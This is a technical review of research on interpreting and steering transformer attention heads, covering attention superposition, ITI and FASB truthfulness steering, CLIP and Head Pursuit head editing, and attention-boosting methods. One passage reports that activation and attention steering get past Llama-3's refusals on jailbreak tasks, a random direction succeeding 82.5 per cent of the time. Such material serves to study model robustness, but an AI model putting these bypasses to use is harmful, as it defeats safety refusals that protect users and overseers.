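This seems at odds with earlier evidence that a few singular pairs can account for an attention decision, but that evidence came from heads and tokens already known to matter for a task. In the toy model that Franco and colleagues used to study singular vectors, scores broke down into a few terms only when the features the head detects were present. Otherwise, many small terms contributed. A method that has to reproduce a head's pattern on every text must also cover many tokens that lack those features, and these may be the hardest to describe with few features. In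 Pythia, Franco and colleagues also found that the breakdowns for the task's token pairs generally became sparser during training, so the model seems to learn to concentrate scores in a few terms.

### Is there attention superposition?

Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence of attention superposition" in 2025. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that they suspected some behaviours were spread over several heads but had no confirmed example in a real language model. Jermyn and Luger worked on both papers. The statements are compatible because the 2025 evidence concerned averages over many features, while confirming an example requires working out how a model produces one particular behaviour.

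Jermyn and colleagues found the most direct evidence for superposition by training transcoders in which each feature could travel through only one head. At the same prediction error, these usually needed two to four times as many active features per token as the unrestricted transcoders, and their features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The team said this moderately increased their belief in superposition, but asked readers to treat all the results like experiments that a colleague might mention at a lab meeting.

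The comparison shows that features work better when they can use several heads, but superposition is only one possible reason. If two heads both copy names and do nothing else, a transcoder restricted to one head per feature needs two features to describe the copying, even though there is no superposition. The unrestricted version can also subtract one pattern from another, which may improve the fit even if the model doesn't combine its heads that way.

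The evidence for representations that cross layers has a similar weakness. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the values of all the heads in layer 4, in layer 10, and in both layers together. At the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. But it would also need about half as many if the two layers contained much the same information, because one joint feature could replace two separate ones. The researchers chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, which makes duplication more likely than in layers chosen at random.

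He and colleagues counted how many of Pythia's original heads it takes to supply 90 per cent of each Lorsa head's output. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one original head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. (The main text puts the share spread over several heads at about 25 per cent, perhaps because it counts only those that need three or more.) The Lorsa head for "you" came almost equally from two original heads. Both perform induction, so here too a researcher could recognise the shared behaviour in either head alone.

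Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together, as in the example of token 5 above. A group of heads that measures the width of a line doesn't qualify, because each head makes sense by itself. Toy models do show this kind of sharing, including one that fits five behaviours into two heads, but Luger and colleagues are unsure whether the toy models capture anything that happens in real heads.

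He and colleagues also cite heads with several behaviours as evidence of superposition. This is weak support, because a head can be polysemantic without superposition. More generally, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) notes that methods such as SAEs and Lorsa do not directly test the superposition hypothesis. These methods look for a sparse description and can find one whether or not the model computes that way.

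Part of the case for attention superposition rests on an analogy with neurons, which is also disputed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from the company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the well-known polysemantic neurons of early image networks. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in one such network's last layer easy to interpret. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the essay a solid contribution but overstated in some ways. The essay's argument about neurons does not settle the question for heads, but it weakens the presumption that what holds for neurons must also hold for heads.

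On balance, there is good evidence that the units giving the most concise description of an attention layer span multiple heads. There is much weaker evidence that individual heads take part in several such units at once, which is what makes superposition a serious obstacle.

### Units too complex to picture

Even if the behaviours were separated, some may still be hard to visualise. Feature visualisation works best for units that read along one direction and write along one direction, and existing methods impose this structure on different parts of the attention head.

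| Method | Where the attention pattern comes from | Output side | Query-key side |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the layer's output | The original heads | One direction | Not modelled |
| Multi-token transcoder | A fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns | One direction | Not modelled |
| Lorsa | Learned, but shared by 64 or 128 units | One direction | 64 or 128 dimensions |
| QK diagonalisation | Learned | Not modelled | One direction on each side, or several |

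Limiting each unit to one output direction splits behaviours such as copying across many units, which is why Lorsa has separate heads for "you", last names and abbreviations. Luger and colleagues think such behaviours may be better understood as single units with many output directions.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to recombine their transcoder features by grouping those that travel through the same heads. They expected many small groups for simple rules, such as "keep" making "mind" more likely, and a few large groups for copying. Instead, group sizes varied smoothly from small to large, whether they asked for few groups or many. The grouping does find meaningful families of features, including one for induction in code, but it gives no natural boundary between behaviours.

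In an earlier attempt, which they called an attention replacement layer, Jermyn and colleagues tried to let each unit have as many dimensions as it needed. They trained a layer with many more heads than the original to produce the same output, with a penalty on each head of

(‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

where W_QK and W_OV stand for the head's QK and OV circuits, and ‖W‖ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Take β = 0.75, and let every singular value be 1. Two unrelated rules, each with one dimension on each side, cost 1 each in separate heads, or 2 in total. In a single head, both sums are 2, and the cost rises to 4^0.75, or 2.8. The penalty therefore favours splitting them. A copying rule with ten dimensions on each side costs 100^0.75, or 32, as a single head. Ten heads that each write along one direction would cost 10 × 10^0.75, or 56, so copying stays whole.

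The trained layer contained heads for specific simple rules and others that appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues blame the training, which has many settings and no clear measure of success. They think the approach could probably work, though not easily.

If a method like this succeeded, its units might still have many dimensions. Luger and colleagues doubt that a sum of rank-one heads can approximate every real head. They hope that most units need only two to six dimensions, which researchers have interpreted before, but some may need nearly as many as a whole head. The evidence so far is mixed. In Llama, matching a category took one dimension on each side, but matching an object's identity took more than six. In experiments by He and colleagues, Lorsa's performance dropped sharply when its queries and keys had fewer than 64 dimensions,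 the number Pythia itself uses, even with the total parameter count fixed. But reproducing a head's full pattern may take more dimensions than the rule a researcher cares about, so 64 is not a reliable estimate of how complex the rules are.

A unit with many dimensions can still have a short description. For example, "copies the attended token" covers thousands of output vectors, and researchers can test it without looking at each one. A unit is harder to describe when nobody knows what its dimensions have in common, which may be true of the answer-selection head. Dozens of pictures, one for each pair of directions, would help little unless somebody could recognise the rule behind them. Luger and colleagues would like to see one such unit worked out in full, and suggest first trying the existing methods on a few early-layer heads that people already understand.

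*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training existing models further so that their attention becomes sparse. After this training, explaining 90 per cent of the behaviour on a copying task took many fewer heads in both GPT-2 and OLMo, another language model. The retrained GPT-2 also almost stopped attending to the marker at the start of the text from layer 5 onwards, which removes a common distraction when reading its attention patterns. But an explanation of the retrained model may not apply to the original, and each head still has as many dimensions as before.

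Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced much of this work, has since changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. The reasons included the need to investigate actual misbehaviour by models and concern that models' written reasoning will become a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

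## Steering what attention heads write

Researchers can steer a head without decomposing it or explaining why it attends where it does. They leave its attention weights unchanged and change the vector it adds to the residual stream, either by adding a chosen direction or by rescaling the whole vector. The best-known methods use labelled examples or lists of words to choose which heads to change and, if they add a direction, which one.

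### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make a language model answer more truthfully. They worked mainly with LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, and with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The dataset supplied about 5,900 answers labelled true or false. Their method, ITI, has five steps.

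1. Run the model on each question followed by one of its answers. At the last token, record r for every head, the average of the values weighted by attention. In LLaMA-7B, r has 128 numbers.
2. Train a probe for each head. This is a linear classifier, p = sigmoid(w · r), that predicts whether the answer is true.
3. Test the probes on answers that were not used for training, and keep the K heads with the most accurate ones.
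4. In each of these heads, choose a direction θ that separates true answers from false ones, and measure the standard deviation σ of r along it.
5. While the model writes its own answer, replace r at every new token with r′ = r + ασθ, where α sets the strength.

The best probe was right 83.3 per cent of the time, while many heads' probes did no better than chance. Always guessing "false" would score about 56 per cent, because the dataset has more false answers than true ones. Li and colleagues tried a range of settings and chose to steer 48 heads, fewer than 5 per cent of the total, at a strength of 15. This strength shifts each head's output by 15 standard deviations, far beyond its usual range.

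Two fine-tuned language models judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. The main score multiplies the truthful and informative rates, because a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always replying "I have no comment", which the prompt allows. Using 5 per cent of the questions to find the heads and directions, ITI raised truthfulness from 31.6 to 49.1 per cent and the combined score from 30.5 to 43.5. Dividing the combined score by truthfulness gives informativeness, which fell from about 97 to 89 per cent. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt instead gave a higher combined score of 49.5, and adding ITI raised that to 51.4.

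The gains were larger in two models already trained to follow instructions. The combined score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 in Alpaca and from 51.5 to 74.0 in Vicuna. These tests used half of the questions at a time to find the directions and the other half to evaluate them, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for LLaMA-7B.

Steering clearly improved some answers. The original model's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was seven years of bad luck, and the steered model's answer was that the pieces would break. Other changes are less convincing. The automatic judge counted the answer as changing from false to true when steering produced the claim that stepping on cracks in the pavement may break your leg. In a blind manual check, Li and colleagues found that the judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

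Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. LLaMA's average loss rose from 2.16 to 2.48, a rise in perplexity from about 8.7 to 11.9, and Vicuna's perplexity roughly doubled. Factual knowledge did not suffer in Li and colleagues' tests. When they steered with the heads, directions and strength taken from TruthfulQA, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), from 89.6 to 91.1 on the quiz questions of TriviaQA, and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

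### Steering only when the answer goes wrong

ITI gives every token the same push, even when the model is already answering correctly. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, use the probes to decide when to steer as well as where. Their method, FASB, starts by generating text normally. After each token, the probes on 24 selected heads estimate the probability that the answer has gone wrong, and the method averages these estimates to get p. If p exceeds a threshold β, it deletes the last 10 tokens and writes them again with steering of strength

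r = p · α

Here r is the steering strength, not the head's average. With α = 60 and β = 0.4, a p of 0.7 gives a strength of 42, a p of 0.45 gives 27, and a p of 0.3 gives no steering. Once steering starts, it continues for the rest of the answer.

Cheng and colleagues compared FASB with earlier methods on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. One of these, contrastive activation addition (CAA), steers the residual stream much as Turner and colleagues did, but averages the difference between positive and negative examples over many pairs. The table gives percentages, and its last column is the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests on other subjects, such as sentiment and common-sense reasoning.

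| Method | Truthful | Informative | Combined | Six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.8 | 99.5 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| ITI | 94.5 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 65.8 |
| CAA | 71.6 | 83.8 | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| FASB with trained probes | 93.9 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 78.8 |
| FASB with class averages | 88.4 | 95.0 | 83.9 | 76.3 |

The version with class averages needs no training. It compares a head's activity with its averages on true and false answers, and steers along the difference between those averages. Another method, SADI, scales selected activations to suit the input. It had a combined score of 76.6 when applied to heads.

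Backtracking was essential. Without it, the version with trained probes had a lower combined score (62.1) than the unsteered model. By the time the probes detect a false answer, the model has already written part of it, and steering the remaining tokens does not correct that part. Deciding whether to steer from the question alone gave 72.6. Adjusting the strength to p was less clearly useful. A fixed strength, applied only when the probes triggered it, scored 82.1 on written answers, slightly more than the adjustable version, but did worse on multiple choice.

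The improvement on the six other tests calls for some caution, because most of it comes from two of them. Accuracy rose from 64.4 to 90.0 per cent on COPA, where the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, and from 60.2 to 93.5 on StoryCloze, where it picks the right ending to a story. On MMLU, FASB with trained probes scored 62.4, slightly less than CAA's 62.6. If the probes take each candidate answer as input, as the method implies, a wrong answer can trigger steering that a right one does not. Some of the gain may then come from the probes detecting right answers rather than from a change in what the model would choose. Reporting how often the probes alone pick the right answer would help to separate these two effects.

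### One added vector per layer

Although ITI changes individual heads, the result is the same as adding one vector to the residual stream. The last thing a head does is multiply r by its output matrix, which is a linear operation. If we add a fixed vector v to r, the head writes

W_O (r + v) = W_O r + W_O v

The first term is what the head would have written anyway. The second is the same for every token and every text. If we steer several heads in a layer, their contributions add up to a single vector u:

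u = Σ_h W_O^h v_h

Adding u to the residual stream straight after the attention layer gives exactly the same model. Li and colleagues point this out and note that one can store u in the layer's bias, so steering needs almost no extra computation.

Take a residual stream of four numbers and two heads, each with an r of two numbers. Head A writes (a, b) to the stream as (a, b, b, 0), and head B writes it as (0, a, 0, b). If we add (1, 2) to the r of head A and (3, −1) to that of head B, the change in the stream is

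(1, 2, 2, 0) + (0, 3, 0, −1) = (1, 5, 2, −1)

Later layers receive this sum, which contains no information about which head it came from. FASB steers the same way, except that the text determines when it adds the vectors and how large they are.

With this kind of steering, a head adds W_O v even if it attends to an irrelevant token and would otherwise write almost nothing. The steering therefore does not make the head more or less active.

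#### What selecting heads contributes

Steering only some heads limits which vectors u can be. In the example, steering only head A can never change the fourth number, and always changes the second and third by the same amount. In LLaMA-7B, each layer has 32 heads of 128 dimensions, or 4,096 dimensions in total, which is also the width of the residual stream. Steering all the heads in a layer can therefore produce any vector, if their output matrices together have full rank. Steering three of them limits u to a 384-dimensional space.

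Steering only selected heads seems to help. In LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues reached a combined score of 42.3 by steering the selected heads, at best 35.4 by steering every head, and 30.5 without steering. They also tried steering single coordinates of r, chosen from across all heads for their large weights in one joint probe. This scored 39.2, but raised the loss on web text from 2.16 to 4.01.

Part of the benefit of selecting heads may come from how ITI sets the size of each push. It scales the push by the head's standard deviation, regardless of how much true and false answers differ in that head. A head that carries no information about truth therefore gets as large a push, relative to its usual activity, as any other head, even though its direction is mostly noise. Leaving such heads out removes that noise. If we instead added the plain difference between each head's averages on true and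 false answers, uninformative heads would contribute little. The sum u would then be an ordinary steering vector, the difference between the layer's average outputs on true and false answers. The comparison by Li and colleagues doesn't show whether selecting heads would still help in that case.

The results from Cheng and colleagues allow a rough comparison between steering heads and steering the residual stream. ITI did much better than CAA on written TruthfulQA answers (76.1 against 60.0), while CAA was slightly ahead on the six other tests (66.8 against 65.8). But ITI adds vectors at many layers, whereas CAA usually adds one at a single layer, and they also find their directions and strengths differently. Any of these differences could explain the scores. A fairer test would use the same layers, examples and vector length, and change only whether u has to come from selected heads.

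### Probe accuracy and causation

Selecting heads by probe accuracy assumes that a head whose activity predicts truth also helps make answers truthful. But a probe, like a list of top examples, shows only a correlation. The head may have copied the information from another token, where an earlier layer computed it. In LLaMA-7B, a probe on all 1,024 heads was right 84.4 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 83.3 per cent for the best head alone. Many heads may therefore contain much the same information, in which case a high score for one head is weak evidence of where the model gets it.

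The direction that a probe reads can also be a poor direction for steering. Suppose the two numbers in r are

r = (t + n, n)

where t is 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones, and n is unrelated variation that affects both numbers. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels n and leaves t. Its weights are (1, −1). But true and false answers differ, on average, only in the first number, so the difference between the averages is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights would also lower the second number, which has nothing to do with truth.

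Li and colleagues found that steering LLaMA-7B along the difference between averages worked better than steering along the probe weights. With each method at its best strength, the combined scores were 42.3 and 34.8, respectively. Random directions scored 31.2, close to the 30.5 without steering. The researchers conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful answers.

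The axes inside a head are arbitrary, which is another reason to steer along the difference between averages rather than the probe's weights. If we change the axes by a matrix B and adjust the output matrix to match, the difference between averages is multiplied by B. The adjusted output matrix cancels B, so the head writes along the same direction as before. The probe's weights are instead multiplied by the transpose of B's inverse, which the output matrix doesn't cancel in general. Steering along the weights can therefore push the residual stream in different directions in two models that compute the same function.

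Successful steering doesn't prove that the selected heads matter either. Adding u could change the answers even if no head ever wrote anything like u by itself. Li and colleagues do not report steering 48 randomly chosen heads, each along its own difference between averages, which would test whether probe accuracy is a good way to select heads. A more direct test of the selected heads would replace their outputs with an average and measure whether truthfulness falls. If it doesn't fall, the heads may still matter, because other heads can compensate.

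### Describing CLIP's heads in words

Researchers have chosen which heads to remove from CLIP based on what those heads write. CLIP represents images and captions in the same space, so we can compare a head's output with the direction given by any sentence. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used this to describe heads in CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer.

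The encoder's final output comes from the residual stream at the class token, so the image's vector is a sum that includes one term for each head:

c_h = P Σ_j A_j W_O W_V x_j

A_j is the attention weight from the class token to token j, and P is the matrix that maps the residual stream into the space shared with text. The formula leaves out normalisation, which Gandelsman and colleagues handle separately. These terms measure only direct contributions, so they exclude any effect a head has by changing the input to later layers.

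Almost all of the direct contribution came from the last four attention layers. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contribution of every feed-forward layer in ViT-L, one of the larger versions, with its average over many images, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent. They then used an algorithm called TextSpan to describe each of the 64 heads in the last four layers.

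1. Collect the head's term c_h for many images, and the CLIP vectors of 3,498 sentences describing images, which ChatGPT had written.
2. Find the sentence along whose direction the head's output varies most from image to image.
3. Remove that direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining sentences, so that a near-synonym can't win the next round.
4. Repeat until there are enough sentences.

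For some heads, the first few sentences all concerned one property. One head's list began with images of six subjects, four people, and the numbers 3 and 10, so the head seems to count. Other heads had lists about colours, textures, shapes, letters or places. Sixty sentences per head preserved most of what the model uses to classify images. Accuracy was still 72.77 per cent when Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output along its 60 directions and replaced the rest with averages.

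Since c_h is also a sum over image patches, it can be used to map which patches contributed to a sentence's direction. In one photograph, a head's strongest sentence was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the contributing patches showed the Eiffel Tower. The sentence and the map together come closer to a feature visualisation than an attention pattern does, because they show what the head writes as well as where it reads.

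The descriptions also helped to correct a mistake that models make on the Waterbirds dataset, which contains photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Models tend to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Gandelsman and colleagues read the sentences for each head, marked the heads whose sentences described locations, and replaced the direct contributions of these heads with their averages. They then measured the model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. For comparison, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

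| Model, from smallest to largest | Original | Best random removal | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

In ViT-L, removing the location heads helped far more than the best random removal, which is good evidence that these heads contributed information about the background. This evidence is stronger than a probe could give because the test changes what the heads write. The much smaller gain in ViT-H suggests that the method may not always find the heads responsible. The test also removed only the heads' direct contributions, so later layers still received their output and could pass on the same information.

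Some heads had no clear theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may not represent a coherent property, that the sentences may not have included the property they represent, or that several heads may make sense only together. The choice of sentences could also make heads look clearer than they are, because after finding certain patterns, such as colours, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more sentences about them. This made those themes more likely to fill a head's list.

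### Editing a concept in language models

Language models have no separate text encoder, so *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) replaces TextSpan's sentences with the model's direction for each token in its vocabulary. These directions form the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which has a chapter based on *Head Pursuit*, describes the method as related to TextSpan.

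Head Pursuit runs the model on many prompts and averages each head's output over the tokens of each prompt. It then finds the vocabulary direction that best matches what the head writes across all the prompts, subtracts the part that this direction explains, and searches again. After each choice, it refits the strengths of all directions chosen so far. In Mistral-7B, a language model with 1,024 heads, the first five words for one head were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". Another head's words were about politics.

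To find heads for a given concept, Basile and colleagues restrict the search to words for that concept, such as the names of countries. They then rank heads by the share of the variation in their output that these words explain. If a head's outputs have a total variance of 10 and the country names account for 4, its score is 0.4. The highest-ranked heads are then multiplied by a number α:

o′ = α o

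The effect of scaling a head's output depends on what the head would have written. It changes a token a lot where the head writes a lot, and hardly at all where the head writes little. No single vector added after the layer can reproduce this, so the choice of heads matters here.

Most of the experiments set α to −1, which reverses the head's output. This changes the residual stream twice as much as removing the head would, and pushes the model away from whatever the head was writing. Basile and colleagues compared each result with those from ten random sets of other heads, each with the same number of heads per layer.

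In TriviaQA, more than 6 per cent of questions have the name of a country as their answer. Reversing 8 heads (0.8 per cent of the total) noticeably lowered the score on those questions, while scores on the other questions fell more gradually. Reversing random heads made no significant difference. Basile and colleagues also selected heads by a simpler method, the average score that each head's output gives directly to country words. Reversing those heads lowered scores on the other questions as much as on the country questions, so the variance ranking seems to find heads more specific to countries.

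Basile and colleagues next tried to reduce toxic text. A language model listed offensive words from Mistral's answers, and the researchers used some of these words to find heads to reverse. A separate classifier then judged the new answers. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts from the web, reversing 16 heads reduced the number of toxic answers to 67 per cent of the original. Reversing random heads left it at 100 per cent, and reversing heads chosen by the simpler selection method reduced it to 79 per cent. On a second set, written to provoke toxic answers, reversing 32 heads reduced the number to 49 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for random heads. Offensive words that had not been used to choose the heads also became rarer, which suggests that the heads deal with something broader than the listed words.

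The method also worked on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a language model that takes images as input. Reversing 16 heads removed almost all words for colours, sentiments or quantities from its captions, depending on the concept chosen. The captions kept more than 80 per cent of their original score for similarity to human ones. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost only the word "pink". Multiplying 32 heads by 5 increased words for the chosen concept by more than 60 per cent.

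In image classification, reversing the 32 highest-ranked heads for a dataset severely reduced accuracy, far more than reversing random heads did. Two digit datasets shared many of their highest-ranked heads, as did two datasets of satellite and aerial images. Heads selected on digits also mattered for recognising traffic signs, perhaps because many signs contain numbers.

Basile and colleagues say that editing as few as 1 per cent of the heads is enough. This holds for the country test, which used 8 heads, but many of the clearest results needed 16 or 32 heads, or about 1.6 or 3.1 per cent.

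The caption results are also partly circular. The method selects heads that write along the directions of colour words, so reversing one of these heads lowers the scores of those words almost by definition. A useful comparison would lower the scores of the colour words directly, without changing any head. If the captions were just as good, the experiment would provide little evidence about how the model handles colour. This objection applies less to the toxicity results, because steering also affected words outside the list.

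### MLP neurons as steering vectors

A researcher can steer a model with an MLP neuron by taking the neuron's fixed output direction from the weights and adding it to the residual stream, which requires no labelled examples or search through words. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this in several open-weight models. They selected neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and the neurons' contributions to the output. The neurons' vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did, without being trained for steering. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

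This is somewhat surprising, given that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), the same two researchers argue that what a neuron adds can be clearer than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron would look polysemantic from a list of its top examples, but it has the same effect in both prompts. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron's vector also kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, which makes it easier to reuse for steering.

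Small groups of neurons can control specific behaviours too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. When the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, steering a few neurons that represent one of these steps changed the answer.

Unlike a neuron, an attention head has no single output direction to steer with. The closest substitutes are the output directions from the singular value decomposition of its OV matrix, which also come straight from the weights. Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 of these, fewer than its roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, so their number need not be an obstacle. But they lack a neuron's nonlinearity, so each may be less likely to represent a single concept. Researchers could test this by selecting singular directions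 based on their top examples, as Shone and Dunlap did with neurons, and comparing how well the singular directions and the neurons steer the same model.

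## Steering where attention heads look

Researchers can change a head's attention weights so that it copies information from different tokens. Changing only what the head writes leaves it attending to the same tokens as before. Convolutional networks have no equivalent, because each channel always applies the same learned weights to the same neighbourhood. In a language model, a user can mark part of the text, such as an instruction, and make some or all of the heads attend to it more.

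### Multiplying a weight, or adding to a score

Some methods multiply the attention weights of the marked tokens by a factor, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to one. Others add a number, called a bias, to the marked tokens' scores before the softmax. As Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, these are the same operation. If token j has score s_j, weight A_j and factor m_j, then

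A_j′ = m_j A_j / Σ_k m_k A_k = exp(s_j + log m_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k + log m_k)

The second equality holds because each A_j is exp(s_j) divided by the same total, which cancels. So multiplying a weight by 5 is the same as adding log 5, or about 1.61, to its score. The result does not depend on the axes inside the head, since only the scores change.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the first token, which acts as an attention sink, 0.2 to an instruction, and 0.1 to each of two other tokens. Multiplying the instruction's weight by 5 changes the four values to 0.6, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1.8. Dividing by 1.8 gives new weights of 0.333, 0.556, 0.056 and 0.056. The instruction has gained 0.356, of which 0.267, or three quarters, came from the sink.

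All the tokens without a boost lose the same fraction of their weight, so the one with the most attention loses the most. In many heads that token is the sink. Attending to a sink may be how a head stays inactive, in which case boosting the instruction also makes the head write more to the residual stream. In the example, the total attention on the three tokens other than the sink rises from 0.4 to 0.67. The bias has both redirected the head's attention and increased its output, and either change could affect the model's answer.

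Multiplying attention weights by a fixed factor has little effect on a head that puts almost no weight on the instruction. A factor of 5 raises a weight of 0.001 to only about 0.005.

### Some heads or all of them

PASTA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, multiplies the attention weights of all tokens outside the marked text by a small number, in selected heads only. To choose the heads, it steers each one and measures the effect on validation examples. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about a thousand heads, so the search is slow. A multiplier of 0.01, which later comparisons used, has the same effect as multiplying the marked tokens' weights by 100. In the example, the instruction's attention weight would rise from 0.2 to 0.96.

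SpotLight, by Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), steers every head but pushes harder on those that attend less to the instruction. If a head gives the instruction a total weight ψ below a target, the method adds log(ψ_target/ψ) to the instruction's attention scores, which multiplies its weight by ψ_target/ψ before normalisation. With a target of 0.3, a head that already gives the instruction 0.4 stays unchanged. A head that gives it 0.2 gets a factor of 1.5, and one that gives it 0.02 gets a factor of 15, which raises the weight to about 0.23.

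InstABoost adds the same bias to every instruction token in every head and layer. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, compared it with the two earlier methods on 15 tasks, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also tested six methods that change the hidden state directly, one of which used a random direction. The table gives average success rates as percentages. In the jailbreak tasks, the aim is to get past the model's refusals.

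| Method | AI persona | Emotion | Jailbreak | Question answering | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 86.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| PASTA | 88.5 | 82.3 | 0.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| SpotLight | 79.0 | 92.7 | 2.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| InstABoost | 92.5 | 88.0 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| Best hidden-state method in each column | 58.5 | 52.7 | 82.5 | 59.0 | 48.0 |

Attention steering clearly helps with personas and emotions. For question answering and toxicity, none of the three methods beat writing the instruction in the prompt. For jailbreaks, the random direction scored 82.5 per cent, which suggests that almost any sufficiently strong disturbance can make refusals fail. InstABoost's lower score of 59.4 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the model was following the boosted instruction, and it doesn't fit the claim by Guardieiro and colleagues that InstABoost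 matches or beats all the baselines.

They give a theoretical account of why boosting works. In a simplified model of a transformer, the instruction and the rest of the prompt each supply rules, and attention divides itself among the rules that apply. Adding a bias B multiplies each instruction rule's share by e^B relative to a competing rule's. If a instruction rules and c competing rules apply, the competing rules need to be stronger by a factor of about

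(a e^B + c) / (a + c)

to override the instruction. For one instruction rule, four competing rules and e^B = 5, the factor is 1.8. The same formula predicts that too large a bias will drown out the user's question, which is also a competing rule.

In a small model trained to apply such rules, increasing the bias meant that an adversarial suffix needed more repetitions to disrupt the reasoning. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 per cent. But the theory assumes that attention concentrates on the rules that apply, so it does not account for a sink that receives most of the attention and supplies no rule.

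#### Losing the question

A language model judged the fluency and relevance of the answers. Strong hidden-state steering tended to make the text repetitive or incoherent. Attention steering mostly kept it fluent, but SpotLight made answers less relevant as its target rose. When told to sound sad and asked to define art, the model described its sadness and ignored the question under SpotLight with a target of 0.4, but still talked about art under InstABoost with a factor of 19.

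However, Guardieiro and colleagues only considered targets up to 0.3 when they tuned SpotLight for the main comparison, and the answer about art was fully relevant at a target of 0.2. The example shows what happens when SpotLight is too strong, but it doesn't show that SpotLight failed this way at the settings that produced the success rates.

### Changing the keys

FlashAttention and similar software compute attention without storing the full table of weights, which saves time and memory. PASTA changes that table, so it cannot use the fast code. SEKA avoids the problem by changing the marked tokens' keys before the model computes any scores. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, write the basic edit as

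k_j′ = k_j + g P k_j

where P keeps only the part of the key that lies in a chosen subspace, and g sets the strength. The score becomes q_i · k_j + g q_i · P k_j, leaving out the usual scaling.

The added term depends on the query, unlike a constant bias. Suppose P keeps only the first of two coordinates, g is 0.5, and a marked token has the key (2, 1). The edited key is (3, 1). The score rises from 3 to 4 for the query (1, 1) but falls from −1 to −2 for the query (−1, 1). SEKA amplifies any existing match or mismatch along the chosen directions, so marking a token does not guarantee it more attention.

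Li and colleagues found the directions by running the model on passages paired with a relevant question, an irrelevant question or no question. For each head, they computed how the keys with and without a relevant question varied together, and used a singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions. A second projection, based on the irrelevant questions, uses the weakest directions, and the full method averages the two edits. SEKA steers only heads whose keys differ enough between relevant and irrelevant questions. Most of these heads are in the middle and later layers.

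They tested SEKA on tasks from the PASTA paper. In one, the prompt gives an old fact and a marked new one, and the model should answer with the new one. In another, the model must replace "he" and "she" with "they". The table includes two versions of SEKA that use random directions instead of learned ones. Scores are out of 100.

| Model and task | No steering | PASTA | SEKA | Random directions, selected heads | Random directions, all heads |
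|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new facts | 45.0 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, pronouns | 93.1 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 90.4 | 42.0 |
| Gemma3-12B, new facts | 45.3 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 | 61.0 |
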